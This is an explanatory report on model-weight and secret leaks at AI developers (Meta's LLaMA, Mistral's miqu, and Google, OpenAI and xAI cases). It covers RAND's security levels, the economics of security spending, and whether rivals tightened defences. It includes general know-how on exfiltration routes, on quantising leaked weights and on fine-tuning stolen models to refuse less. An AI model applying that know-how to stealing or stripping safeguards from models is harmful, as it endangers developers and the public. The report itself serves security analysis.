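# Leaks and thefts at AI developers and whether rival labs tightened security afterward

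## What AI developers can lose and how their security is graded

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence keep much of their work secret. Since 2023, Meta, Google, OpenAI, the French start-up Mistral and Elon Musk's company xAI have each lost, or say they have lost, trained models, engineering files or records of internal discussions that they meant to control. In one case a hacker broke in, but more often the person responsible already had authorized access as an employee, researcher or customer.

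Each loss gave rival developers of leading models a reason to check their own defences. It is hard to tell whether they did, because companies seldom describe their security in detail and have other reasons to spend money on it, including new laws and the growing abilities of their models. Judging this requires knowing what can be stolen and how specialists grade the protection around it.

### What a thief can take

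Security researchers worry most about model weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up most of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts these numbers to improve its predictions. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run and alter the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer because that one file holds the result of its spending on data, computing and research. Reported training costs had by then reached $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The report estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model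 reads and writes). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, keep logs and ban accounts. These controls don't apply to stolen weights, which the thief can run on other computers. The thief can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, so that it refuses fewer requests.

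The developer also can't get the file back. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. It can't disable stolen weights the way it can disable a stolen password by changing it, because the copy runs on the thief's machines and never needs to contact the developer. Lawyers can press a website to remove a download link, but they can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, referring to Meta's LLaMA and a model from Mistral.

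The size of a leading model's weights helps defenders, because transferring terabytes of data is slow and conspicuous. This protection is limited, because a thief can shrink each weight to four bits and still have a model that performs decently. In some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities.

Algorithmic secrets are far less bulky. They are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models, such as a better way to clean data, a cheaper training method, or a trick that makes a finished model run faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain each year from better methods alone.

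A secret of this kind may be a few sentences long. It is recorded in code, documents and chat messages, and remembered by the people who use it. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which nearly all current language models depend on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method provides nothing to run but can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. Anyone who had stolen it before publication would have kept the advantage from one generation of models to the next. They would also have needed chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, although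 a thief without those could sell the idea to somebody who had them. Some secrets keep their value for years, others for only weeks before another laboratory finds the same thing.

Source code, the programs that train and run models, falls between the two. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines, too much to memorize, and a copy gives a thief working methods, while a conversation would give only an outline. Stolen code can also help someone steal the weights, since a thief who has the software that guards them can look for flaws in it at leisure.

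Chip and data-centre designs matter most at companies like Google, which designs its own AI processors and the systems that make thousands of them work together. A thief would need a manufacturer, money and considerable time to turn a stolen chip design into hardware. But the files could spare a competitor years of trial and error, and a country that has trouble buying advanced chips would clearly want them.

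In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so a paying customer who asks enough questions can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights.

### RAND's five security levels

Comparing companies, or one company before and after a scare, requires a common measure. The usual one is the scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, in the 2024 RAND report. For the report, Nevo and colleagues defined five grades of attacker by skill, time, money and access. They interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies, and with the experts' help scored how feasible each method of theft would be for each grade. They generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method it blocks.

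| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough means of that attacker | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware login keys; security tests by an outside firm |
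| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with good access and far less money | No direct reading of the weights, even for authorised staff; approval by two people; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware caps on outgoing data; no phones near the weights; a security team of about 100 |
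| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of defence |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. An insider here is an employee, contractor or customer who misuses legitimate access.

The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. They range from attacking outdated software to bribery, planting a spy among job applicants, and armed break-ins. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The tables for the five security levels contain about 164 defensive measures. Nevo and colleagues identified eight urgent priorities, including giving fewer people access to the weights, keeping copies in fewer places, and setting up programmes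 against insider threats. They judged most of the eight achievable within about a year, and wrote that leading developers had not yet fully implemented them.

The list has to be long because strong security in one place doesn't make up for weak security in another. A company may guard its main copy of the weights well and still lose the model through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

For the episodes since 2023, the important boundary is between SL2 and SL3. SL2 amounts to thorough, up-to-date industry practice, but it doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could fully meet SL2 and still be poorly protected against an engineer who copies files before resigning.

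RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, had minor disagreements about the details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a determined major power. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of the first version of a standard for data centres at that level.

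RAND also presents the levels as a rough guide, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a claim that a company has reached SL3 is a judgement about its defences that people can reasonably dispute. RAND hoped that companies would use the levels as a blueprint for their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie safeguards, including security, to what a model can do. In 2024 those policies often named the attackers a company should be able to resist but had no concrete plan for resisting them.

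The scale grades only the protection of weights. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a parallel set of five levels and count 44 routes of attack. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic secrets at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

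### The basic controls

A handful of measures come up again and again in what developers say they did after an incident.

Access limits reduce the number of people who can reach an asset. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights and no more than 50 work with them directly inside an isolated network. The experts disagreed about the right number. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

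Two-person approval means that a sensitive action, such as changing the code that protects the weights, can't be completed by one person alone. RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours at SL4, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose a change and approve it overnight.

Model weights are large files, so limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them makes them slower to steal. A researcher allowed to take out one gigabyte a month would need more than 80 years to steal a one-terabyte model. RAND advises planning as if the useful part of the file were at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to about eight years. Several people conspiring could do it faster still, so RAND also recommends a firm limit on how many accounts get an allowance. The experts disagreed about this control too, with some considering it extremely useful and others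 considering it ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work.

An isolated network has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary systems, so a thief has to carry the data out physically. Staff vetting means checking employees' backgrounds before they get access and repeating the check at intervals for the most sensitive posts. RAND suggests every six months for people who can reach the weights. Colleagues can also spot warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of exfiltration, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

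Watermarking hides a distinctive mark in a file, or in the text a model produces, so that the owner can recognise a leaked copy and perhaps trace it to the person who received it. It doesn't prevent copying, but it can deter leaks.

Most of these controls protect large files better than ideas. A cap of one gigabyte a month doesn't stop someone from leaking a training method that fits in a text message. To protect that kind of secret, a company has to rely on limiting who knows it and where they discuss it.

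### Leaks and thefts, 2023 to 2026

Each date below is when the episode became public, and "alleged" marks an accusation by a company or by prosecutors. The contents of the recorder in the last row are unknown. OpenAI found them encrypted, according to a Justice Department release relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

| Became public | Developer | What was taken | Route |
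|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Meta | Weights of the LLaMA models | Public download link, after Meta had shared the weights with outside researchers |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an early model | Employee of a customer with early access |
| March 2024 | Google | Files on AI chips and data-centre systems | Engineer with legitimate access |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Details from employees' discussions of its technology | Hacker in an internal forum, early 2023 |
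| January 2025 | OpenAI | Model outputs, for distillation (alleged) | Queries that OpenAI linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer |
| August 2025 | xAI | Confidential company files (alleged) | Departing engineer |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Recorder in an executive conference room, placed by an engineer (alleged) |

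## Why a breach at one developer might or might not change its rivals

When one AI company suffers a theft, its rivals learn something about their own risk. They may also face awkward questions from customers, or gain some of the victim's business. Whether they then change their security depends on how much they learn, how much a fix would cost them, and how much of the damage from a theft they would bear themselves.

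### How a rival could react

A rival's most direct reaction is to revise its estimate of the threat. Security staff can only guess how often thieves will try to take their company's secrets. A confirmed theft at a similar company shows them that somebody is trying and that at least one method works. It may also prompt them to check their own logs. Haislip, Kolev and colleagues (2019) point out in *The economic cost of cybersecurity breaches* that news of one breach raises the suspicion that other firms in the industry have had one too and either missed it or didn't disclose it.

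A breach at a rival changes a developer's estimate of its own risk more if the developer hadn't expected that kind of breach. One that already assumes foreign intelligence services want its model weights learns little from another attempt to steal them, but one that had never worried about outside researchers passing files on could learn a lot from seeing it happen to a rival.

A rival can also use the details of a breach to find and fix the same weakness. Finding a weakness is often harder than closing it, so an account of how the thief got in saves other companies much of the work. If a court filing describes how an employee got files past the monitoring software, any other company can test whether the same method works on its own systems. It can't do that if the only public detail is that "hackers accessed an internal system."

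Outside pressure can lead a company to tighten security when it otherwise wouldn't. Business customers may ask for proof that their data is safe, and investors may worry that a company they own will be breached next. In an experiment by Andrea Seaton Kelton and Robin Pennington, described in NC State's *Study Finds Companies May Be Wise to Share Cybersecurity Efforts*, investors marked down a company that had suffered no breach after another firm in its industry had one. They marked it down least if it had disclosed its own security programme. That gives companies a reason to publish a reassuring description of their security, whether or not they improve it. Governments can go further and respond to a breach at one company by imposing legal duties on all of them.

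Engineers and security specialists also move between the leading developers, and they know which controls their last employer used and perhaps which incidents it never announced. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can say, but a new head of security can insist on a control that worked at a former employer without revealing that company's secrets. Companies also lose secrets when staff move to rivals. Developers can warn one another privately as well.

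### What gets in the way

A rival can't react to a theft it hasn't heard of, and victims have good reasons to say nothing, since disclosure invites lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and copycat attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), cited by Haislip and colleagues, argued that firms often succeed in hiding attacks. The hack of OpenAI's internal forum became public more than a year after it happened. Until then, a rival would have needed a private source to learn anything from it.

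Secrecy also hides how rivals react, because outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that tightened its security without saying so from one that did nothing. A company that finds the same weakness in its own defences will want to fix it quietly, since announcing the fix would tell attackers that the weakness had existed.

Some rivals aren't vulnerable to the same kind of breach. A company that never gives outsiders a copy of its weights can't lose them through an outside researcher, and one that publishes its weights has no reason to guard them afterwards. Such differences are legitimate reasons to do nothing, but they are also easy to use as an excuse, because almost any company can find some way in which it differs from the victim.

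Security also slows research, as some of RAND's experts complained. A developer racing to release a model may expect to lose more from a few weeks' delay than from a theft that probably won't happen, and it can't count on its competitors to accept the same delay.

Finally, much of the harm would fall on other people. If criminals stole a powerful model, stripped out its safeguards and used it to attack hospitals, the developer would lose some sales and reputation, but the hospitals and their patients would suffer most. Economists call such harms to others externalities. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that they may lead to "rational underinvestment in cybersecurity by the private sector". Even a company that understands the danger may therefore spend less on security than the public would want.

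### The Gordon-Loeb model of security spending

A standard model in the economics of security allows rough estimates of the size of these effects. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) calculated how much a company should spend to protect a set of information if it cares only about its own money.

Let v be the probability of a breach if the company adds nothing to its existing protection, and L the loss if one happens. (In the 2002 article, L already includes the probability that anybody attacks at all. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, puts that probability into v instead, which is simpler and is the version used here.) The expected loss is v times L. The company then spends an extra amount z, and the probability of a breach falls to

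v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how much protection the money buys. If α is one per $1 million, the first million halves the probability, the second brings it down to a third of where it started, and the ninth to a tenth. Each million helps less than the one before.

The company wants the smallest possible total of spending and remaining expected loss, z + vL/(αz + 1). One more dollar is worth spending as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. The reduction from the next dollar is αvL/(αz + 1)², and setting this equal to 1 and solving for z gives the best amount:

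z* = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

If vαL is 1 or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the company should spend nothing extra.

Suppose a developer would lose $10 billion if someone stole its weights. All the inputs in this table are invented, so only the comparisons between rows matter.

| Case | v | L | α | Best extra spending | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2% | $10bn | one per $1m | $13.1m | 0.14% |
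| A rival's breach doubles the estimated risk | 4% | $10bn | one per $1m | $19.0m | 0.20% |
| The company also counts $90bn of harm to the public | 2% | $100bn | one per $1m | $43.7m | 0.04% |
| A rival's breach reveals a fix twice as effective | 2% | $10bn | two per $1m | $9.5m | 0.10% |

Doubling the estimated risk raises spending by less than 50%, because spending grows with the square root of the risk. The company therefore tightens its security but still estimates its remaining risk as higher than it did before the news.

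Counting harm to the public has a much larger effect on how much to spend. A company that ignores the $90 billion in public harm stops spending on security at $13.1 million. Spending another $30.6 million would cut the combined expected loss to the company and the public by about $97 million, but most of that benefit would go to people who don't pay for the company's security. In this example, even alarming news from a rival closes only a small part of the gap between the spending that is best for the company and the spending that is best for everyone.

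In the last row's example, a breach at a rival reveals a better fix. The company's best response is to spend less on security, and it still becomes safer. A security budget that didn't grow after an incident therefore doesn't show that nothing improved.

The results depend heavily on α, the amount of spending needed to halve the risk. If α were $200 million instead of $1 million, the best extra spending would be zero at a 2 percent risk and about $83 million at a 4 percent risk. Protection against the most capable states may well be this expensive. One incident might then make no difference to a company or might prompt a large security programme, depending on how close the company already was to the level of risk that justifies extra spending.

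Gordon and Loeb also examined a different formula for the remaining risk, v raised to the power αz + 1, under which very vulnerable information is very expensive to protect. With one set of numbers, extra spending was worthwhile only when the vulnerability v was between about 10 and 70 percent. They give the example of a company trying to sell a division, where so many people know about the plan that watching them all would cost more than it saved. A training method known to hundreds of researchers poses a somewhat similar problem. A rival that learned such a method had leaked from another laboratory might decide that guarding its own was hopeless, and could sensibly respond by spending less on security.

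For both formulas, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount of extra spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. With the formula in the table, the ceiling is 25 percent. Other researchers have since extended the result to many more formulas and found some for which it fails.

The model leaves out much that matters for AI. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company is indifferent to risk, and they exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, which is how some people would describe the weights of a leading model. They also assume that everything happens at one moment and that protection has no fixed costs, whereas an isolated data centre is nearly all fixed cost. Attackers in the model don't respond to defences, but real attackers may move to an easier target, one of the complications that Farrow and Szanton (2016) add in *Cybersecurity Investment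 Guidance*. If one developer's improvements send thieves to its rivals, the rivals have a reason to improve too. The model counts delayed research only if someone converts the delay into dollars and adds it to z. The inputs are hard to know even for ordinary firms. *Investing in Cybersecurity* names the value of the information and the probability of a breach as the two main sources of imprecision.

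### What happened in other industries

Researchers have looked for peer reactions among ordinary companies, where there have been hundreds of breaches and many firms publish accounts. The study closest to this question is *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance: Evidence from Data Breaches* (2022), by Musaib Ashraf, an accounting researcher at Michigan State University. Ashraf examined how firms that had not been breached changed after breaches at other firms. They later had fewer material weaknesses in their internal controls, meaning faults in their checks on financial reporting serious enough to let a major error through. The pattern held when Ashraf counted only information technology weaknesses, and when the analysis controlled for unobserved differences between firms that change over time. The firms were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management after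 a peer's breach.

This is evidence that companies learn from one another's misfortunes. But a firm with excellent controls over its financial reporting can still let 500 engineers copy its most valuable file.

In *From Shares to Shields* (2024), Mahtab Karimi, an economist at the University of Washington, found a reaction more directly relevant to insiders: companies with employee stock ownership plans enrolled more of their staff after a breach elsewhere in their industry. These plans give staff shares that they generally can't touch until they retire or leave. The idea is that employees who own part of the company take more care and watch their colleagues. Karimi took the first breach that exposed more than 500 people's data in each narrowly defined industry, and followed public companies in that industry that had never had a breach. From two to five years afterwards, the share of their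 staff in the plans was 3 to 4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, with 7 to 10 percent more employee owners.

If that is a reaction to the breach, it is slow. Karimi also found that the breached companies themselves enrolled more staff, but the effect disappeared once she accounted for conditions in the industry and the local labour market. That is a reason to be a little careful about the result for their peers, since other changes in an industry can easily look like a response to a breach.

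A company may respond to a breach elsewhere with precautions that don't improve its security. According to *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings*, firms in the same industry and area as a breached company hold more cash afterwards, which would help them survive a breach but not prevent one.

A comparison of attacked and unattacked organisations is less encouraging. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with an unattacked organisation of similar size in the same narrow industry, and compared the security products both groups had installed in 2018 and in 2022. The attacked group went from an average of 1.31 to 1.91 of four core product types, such as firewalls and systems that control who can log in to what, while the unattacked group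 went from 1.41 to 1.37.

The victims added core protection, while similar firms in their industries, on average, did not. Hajizada and colleagues designed the study to measure how victims respond, and they didn't check whether the unattacked firms had heard about the attacks. Still, if an attack on a peer were nearly as persuasive as an attack on one's own firm, the unattacked firms should have added some core protection. Their average across all twelve types of security product did rise, from 2.01 to 3.59, which the researchers attribute to the general growth of security spending.

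Share prices and audit fees are two measures of the outside pressure that a peer's breach creates. Haislip and colleagues studied 353 hacks that US-listed companies disclosed between 2010 and early 2018, using 11,508 observations of other companies in the same industries. The other companies' shares did 0.13 percent worse than the market over the three days around the announcement, and 0.76 percent worse from five days before it to ten days after. In a separate comparison covering 47,386 company-years, audit fees were about 6 percent higher for companies in an industry where a breach had come to light that year. These effects are small for any one company, and a 6 percent larger audit bill won't persuade a board to rebuild its data centres.

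Researchers disagree about whether a breach raises or lowers the share prices of the victim's competitors. Jeong, Lee and Lim (2019), in *Information security breaches and IT security investments*, examined 118 breaches from 2010 to 2017 and found that competitors gained market value, apparently because investors expected them to take business from the victim. Haislip and colleagues found that peers lost value, though less in industries with few large competitors. The disagreement may partly be explained by how they chose peers, since Haislip and colleagues used everyone in the same industry category, while Jeong, Lee and Lim looked up each victim's competitors. Advanced AI has few large competitors, so investors may well see a breach at one developer as good news for its rivals.

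These findings may not carry over to AI developers. The studies average over hundreds or thousands of companies, while there are perhaps ten developers of leading models. Most of the breaches studied exposed customers' personal or financial data, which companies often have to report, whereas the AI episodes mostly concern the company's own secrets. Several of the developers were privately owned for most of the period since 2023, so they had no share price to fall. None of the studies measured the controls that matter most for model weights, such as how many people can copy them.

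As a rough guide, companies seem to react to their peers' breaches, but modestly, sometimes years later, and often in ways other than strengthening security. The only strong reason to expect a much larger reaction from AI developers is that the asset is worth far more to them and to potential thieves. There are too few companies and incidents to settle the matter statistically, so the episodes have to be examined one at a time.

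### Five questions for each episode

A security measure that came after a breach may not have been caused by it. Jeong, Lee and Lim link the 2013 breach at Target, a US retailer that lost millions of customers' card details, to later security efforts elsewhere. After the breach, Karenann Terrell, the chief information officer of its competitor Walmart, stressed the need for continuous testing and better network security. Worldwide spending on information security then grew by 7.9 percent in 2014 and 8.2 percent in 2015. These events are consistent with Target's breach having changed its competitors. But Terrell's remarks don't establish that Walmart installed anything, and the worldwide total doesn't show how much of the growth, if any, was due to one breach.

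The chapters on individual episodes therefore ask the same five questions each time:

1. Did rivals know about the incident, and from when?
2. Did a rival change a control afterwards?
3. Does the change address the route that the thief used?
4. Was the change already under way?
5. Does another cause explain it as well?

The date in the first question is when a rival could have learned of the loss, which may be long after the theft. Anything a rival did before then can't be a reaction, unless somebody had told the rival privately.

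A control, in the second question, is a measure that makes theft harder or makes it easier to detect, such as a shorter access list or a limit on outgoing data. A blog post about the importance of security doesn't count. If no change is visible, the right answer is that none is known, because a company may have changed its controls without announcing it.

A rival that has learned from a breach, rather than reacting out of general alarm, will guard against the method used in it. If an engineer at one company copies design files and a rival begins checking large file transfers by its own staff, the breach plausibly prompted the change. If the rival instead buys better protection against outside hackers, it may still have acted because of the news, but it hasn't fixed the weakness the news revealed.

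An earlier announcement, budget or job advertisement can show that a rival was already planning a security control before the incident. Big security projects take months or years to plan, so a control that appears three weeks after an incident was probably in preparation before it. The incident may still have brought the control forward, which would be a smaller but real effect.

The fifth question is usually the hardest to answer because company policies, new laws and more capable models also gave developers reasons to tighten security. If one of these would have led a developer to adopt the same control at about the same time, the control can't be attributed to the incident, though the incident may have made the decision easier.

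A strong argument that an incident changed a rival needs a yes to the first three questions and a no to the last two. Most cases will not meet all five conditions, and how much that matters depends on the quality of the evidence. This table ranks evidence from most to least reliable.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated technical documents, such as a security standard with a version history or an outside assessor's report | That a particular control existed by a certain date | Companies publish few of them, and they seldom give the reason for a change |
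| Court records and sworn testimony | How a theft happened and which controls the victim had | They rarely cover rivals, and an allegation is not a finding |
| Published company policies | What a company promised, and when | The control may come much later, or never |
| Statements by named executives or employees | Why the company says it acted | The speaker usually wants the company to look careful |
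| Job advertisements | That a company planned to expand its security staff | A vacancy protects nothing |
| Press reports based on anonymous sources | Changes that a company would not announce | Readers can't judge who is talking or how much that person saw |

The ranking applies to evidence that a control exists, and it is nearly reversed for evidence of why a company adopted it. A technical document might prove that a company began limiting outgoing data in a certain month without explaining the reason, while an anonymous employee might say that everyone was frightened by a breach at a rival. Any claim that a breach caused a rival's change needs both kinds of evidence and is only as reliable as the weaker of the two.

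## Weights passed on by people allowed to have them: LLaMA and Mistral

In the first two losses, at Meta in 2023 and at Mistral in 2024, someone with a legitimate copy of a model's weights apparently passed it on. Both companies had given copies to outsiders they had chosen, and neither loss seems to have involved hacking.

### How LLaMA got out

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models ranging from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta wanted researchers without huge computing budgets to be able to study such models and work on known faults, such as bias and false statements. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to academics, people at government and civil society organisations, and industry laboratories. The licence ruled out commercial use.

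Applicants for the LLaMA weights filled in a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed them a link, which they pasted into a short program that downloaded the files, according to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository. After that the weights were on the recipient's own computer, and only the licence restricted their use.

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so the file's owner has no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* quoted researchers who had downloaded the files and considered them genuine. One of them, Matthew Di Ferrante, had compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and found that they matched. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language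 model widely available online* reported that somebody also opened a pull request, a proposed edit to a software project, to add a link to the torrent to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described in *llama-dl* finding the leaker's personal download link inside the torrent, still working. Presser published a one-line command that used the link to fetch all 235 gigabytes in under two hours, compared with about six for the torrent. Meta shut off the link a couple of hours later, but Presser had copied the files to another storage service and changed the command to fetch them from there.

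Meta had sent that link to one applicant, so it may well have been able to tell from its records whose it was. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source, and it isn't known to have named anyone since.

Meta then turned to copyright law. It asked for copies that users had put online to be removed, and Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, warned users against uploading the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. On 20 March a contractor for Meta sent GitHub the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which targeted Presser's project. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, made up of Presser's project and other users' copies of it.

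These were copies of Presser's project, which contained a command for downloading the weights from somewhere else. The torrent had been circulating for 17 days by then, and GitHub had no control over it. Users knew this. When edmundronald asked for a torrent of a model derived from LLaMA in *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, another user guessed that the purpose was to keep it out of reach of Meta's copyright notices.

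Meta hardly changed its public position. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said "the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Meta also said that it wouldn't give up its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023). Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, because the public still had little access to the model while any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

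### The senators' letter and the release of Llama 2

In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) dated 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release.

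The senators accepted that outside access helps researchers find flaws and keeps a few companies from dominating AI. They objected that Meta seemed to have released the model without any serious assessment of how people might abuse it. For example, they said LLaMA would write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT would refuse.

The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. Several directly concerned security. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done to prevent them from sharing the model, and whether it had changed its practices since. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA in a restricted environment that Meta would run, or through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's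 servers.

Meta isn't known to have published a reply, so the number of researchers it approved and any changes to its vetting remain unknown. At a staff meeting that week, Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an open approach to AI research, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

Several experts took Meta's side. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but that it was smaller and less capable than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He added that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had since released a better model with 40 billion weights, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference to the spread of the technology. This is a reasonable defence of releasing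 LLaMA, but it doesn't show that Meta's approval process worked.

Within days of the letter, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* reported that Meta was working on a version that businesses could use. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2, including its weights, free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023, *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama*). Meta argued that this was safer than keeping the model closed, because many more people would test it and find problems to fix. Some limits remained on paper, in an acceptable use policy that prohibited using the model for illegal purposes or to harass or defraud people (Axios, 2023, *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use*).

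The first LLaMA received more than 100,000 access requests in about five months. Llama 2 received more than 150,000 download requests in its first week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). People still had to request a download, and the links expired after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads, according to Meta's instructions. Expiring links limit the kind of shortcut that Presser found, but they don't stop a recipient from sharing the files. There was also little left to protect, since Llama 2 was open to both businesses and researchers.

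There is little evidence that the leak pushed Meta into opening its models, though one Hugging Face user later wrote that Llama 2 would never have existed without it. Meta doesn't mention the leak in its announcement of Llama 2, and it had described its work as open science before anything leaked. It also had a commercial reason to release a free model while its competitors were charging for theirs. At most, the leak made the decision easier, since Meta had already seen the public get hold of one of its models and had judged the consequences tolerable.

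### How the Mistral model got out

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face without saying who had trained it. A link to the model appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in users' tests it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher.

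They suspected Mistral partly because miqu used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. This format, which developers set during training, is the way a user's question must be laid out for the model to handle it properly. The name was another clue, and VentureBeat reported that Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether it stood for "Mistral quantized". Some users thought Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, since the company was already known for releasing models without fanfare.

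On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly".

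Mensch left a comment on the page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but he didn't ask Hugging Face to take the file down. A removal request would probably have failed anyway. When one user proposed deleting the model out of respect for Mistral in *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, others answered that they would upload it again or share it by torrent.

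Mistral could joke about the leak because the model was months old, the company had better ones on the way, and the leak gave it a good deal of free publicity. The model was still valuable, since users rated it above most of the models they could legally download.

### What quantisation does to a stolen model

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer digits. LLaMA's four models have roughly 118 billion weights between them, so the 235-gigabyte download works out at two bytes, or 16 bits, per weight. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a four-bit number can take only 16.

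A common method divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If the weights in one block lie between −0.8 and 0.7, sixteen evenly spaced values cover that range in steps of 0.1. The computer then stores a weight of 0.3271 as "3 steps" and reads it back as 0.3, permanently losing the remaining 0.0271. The model still works because each answer depends on billions of weights, and most of the small errors don't matter much.

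The main benefit of lower precision to someone with a leaked model is that it saves memory. The largest LLaMA model needs about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than any single graphics card had at the time, but about 65 at eight bits. A user whom Presser quoted was running it within days on one rented 80-gigabyte card for $1.50 an hour. On 12 March, nine days after the leak, the programmer cedrickchee posted instructions for running four-bit LLaMA on cards with as little as 6 gigabytes (*Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer*, 2023). The smallest model needs about 3.5 gigabytes at that precision, so an ordinary gaming computer could run it.

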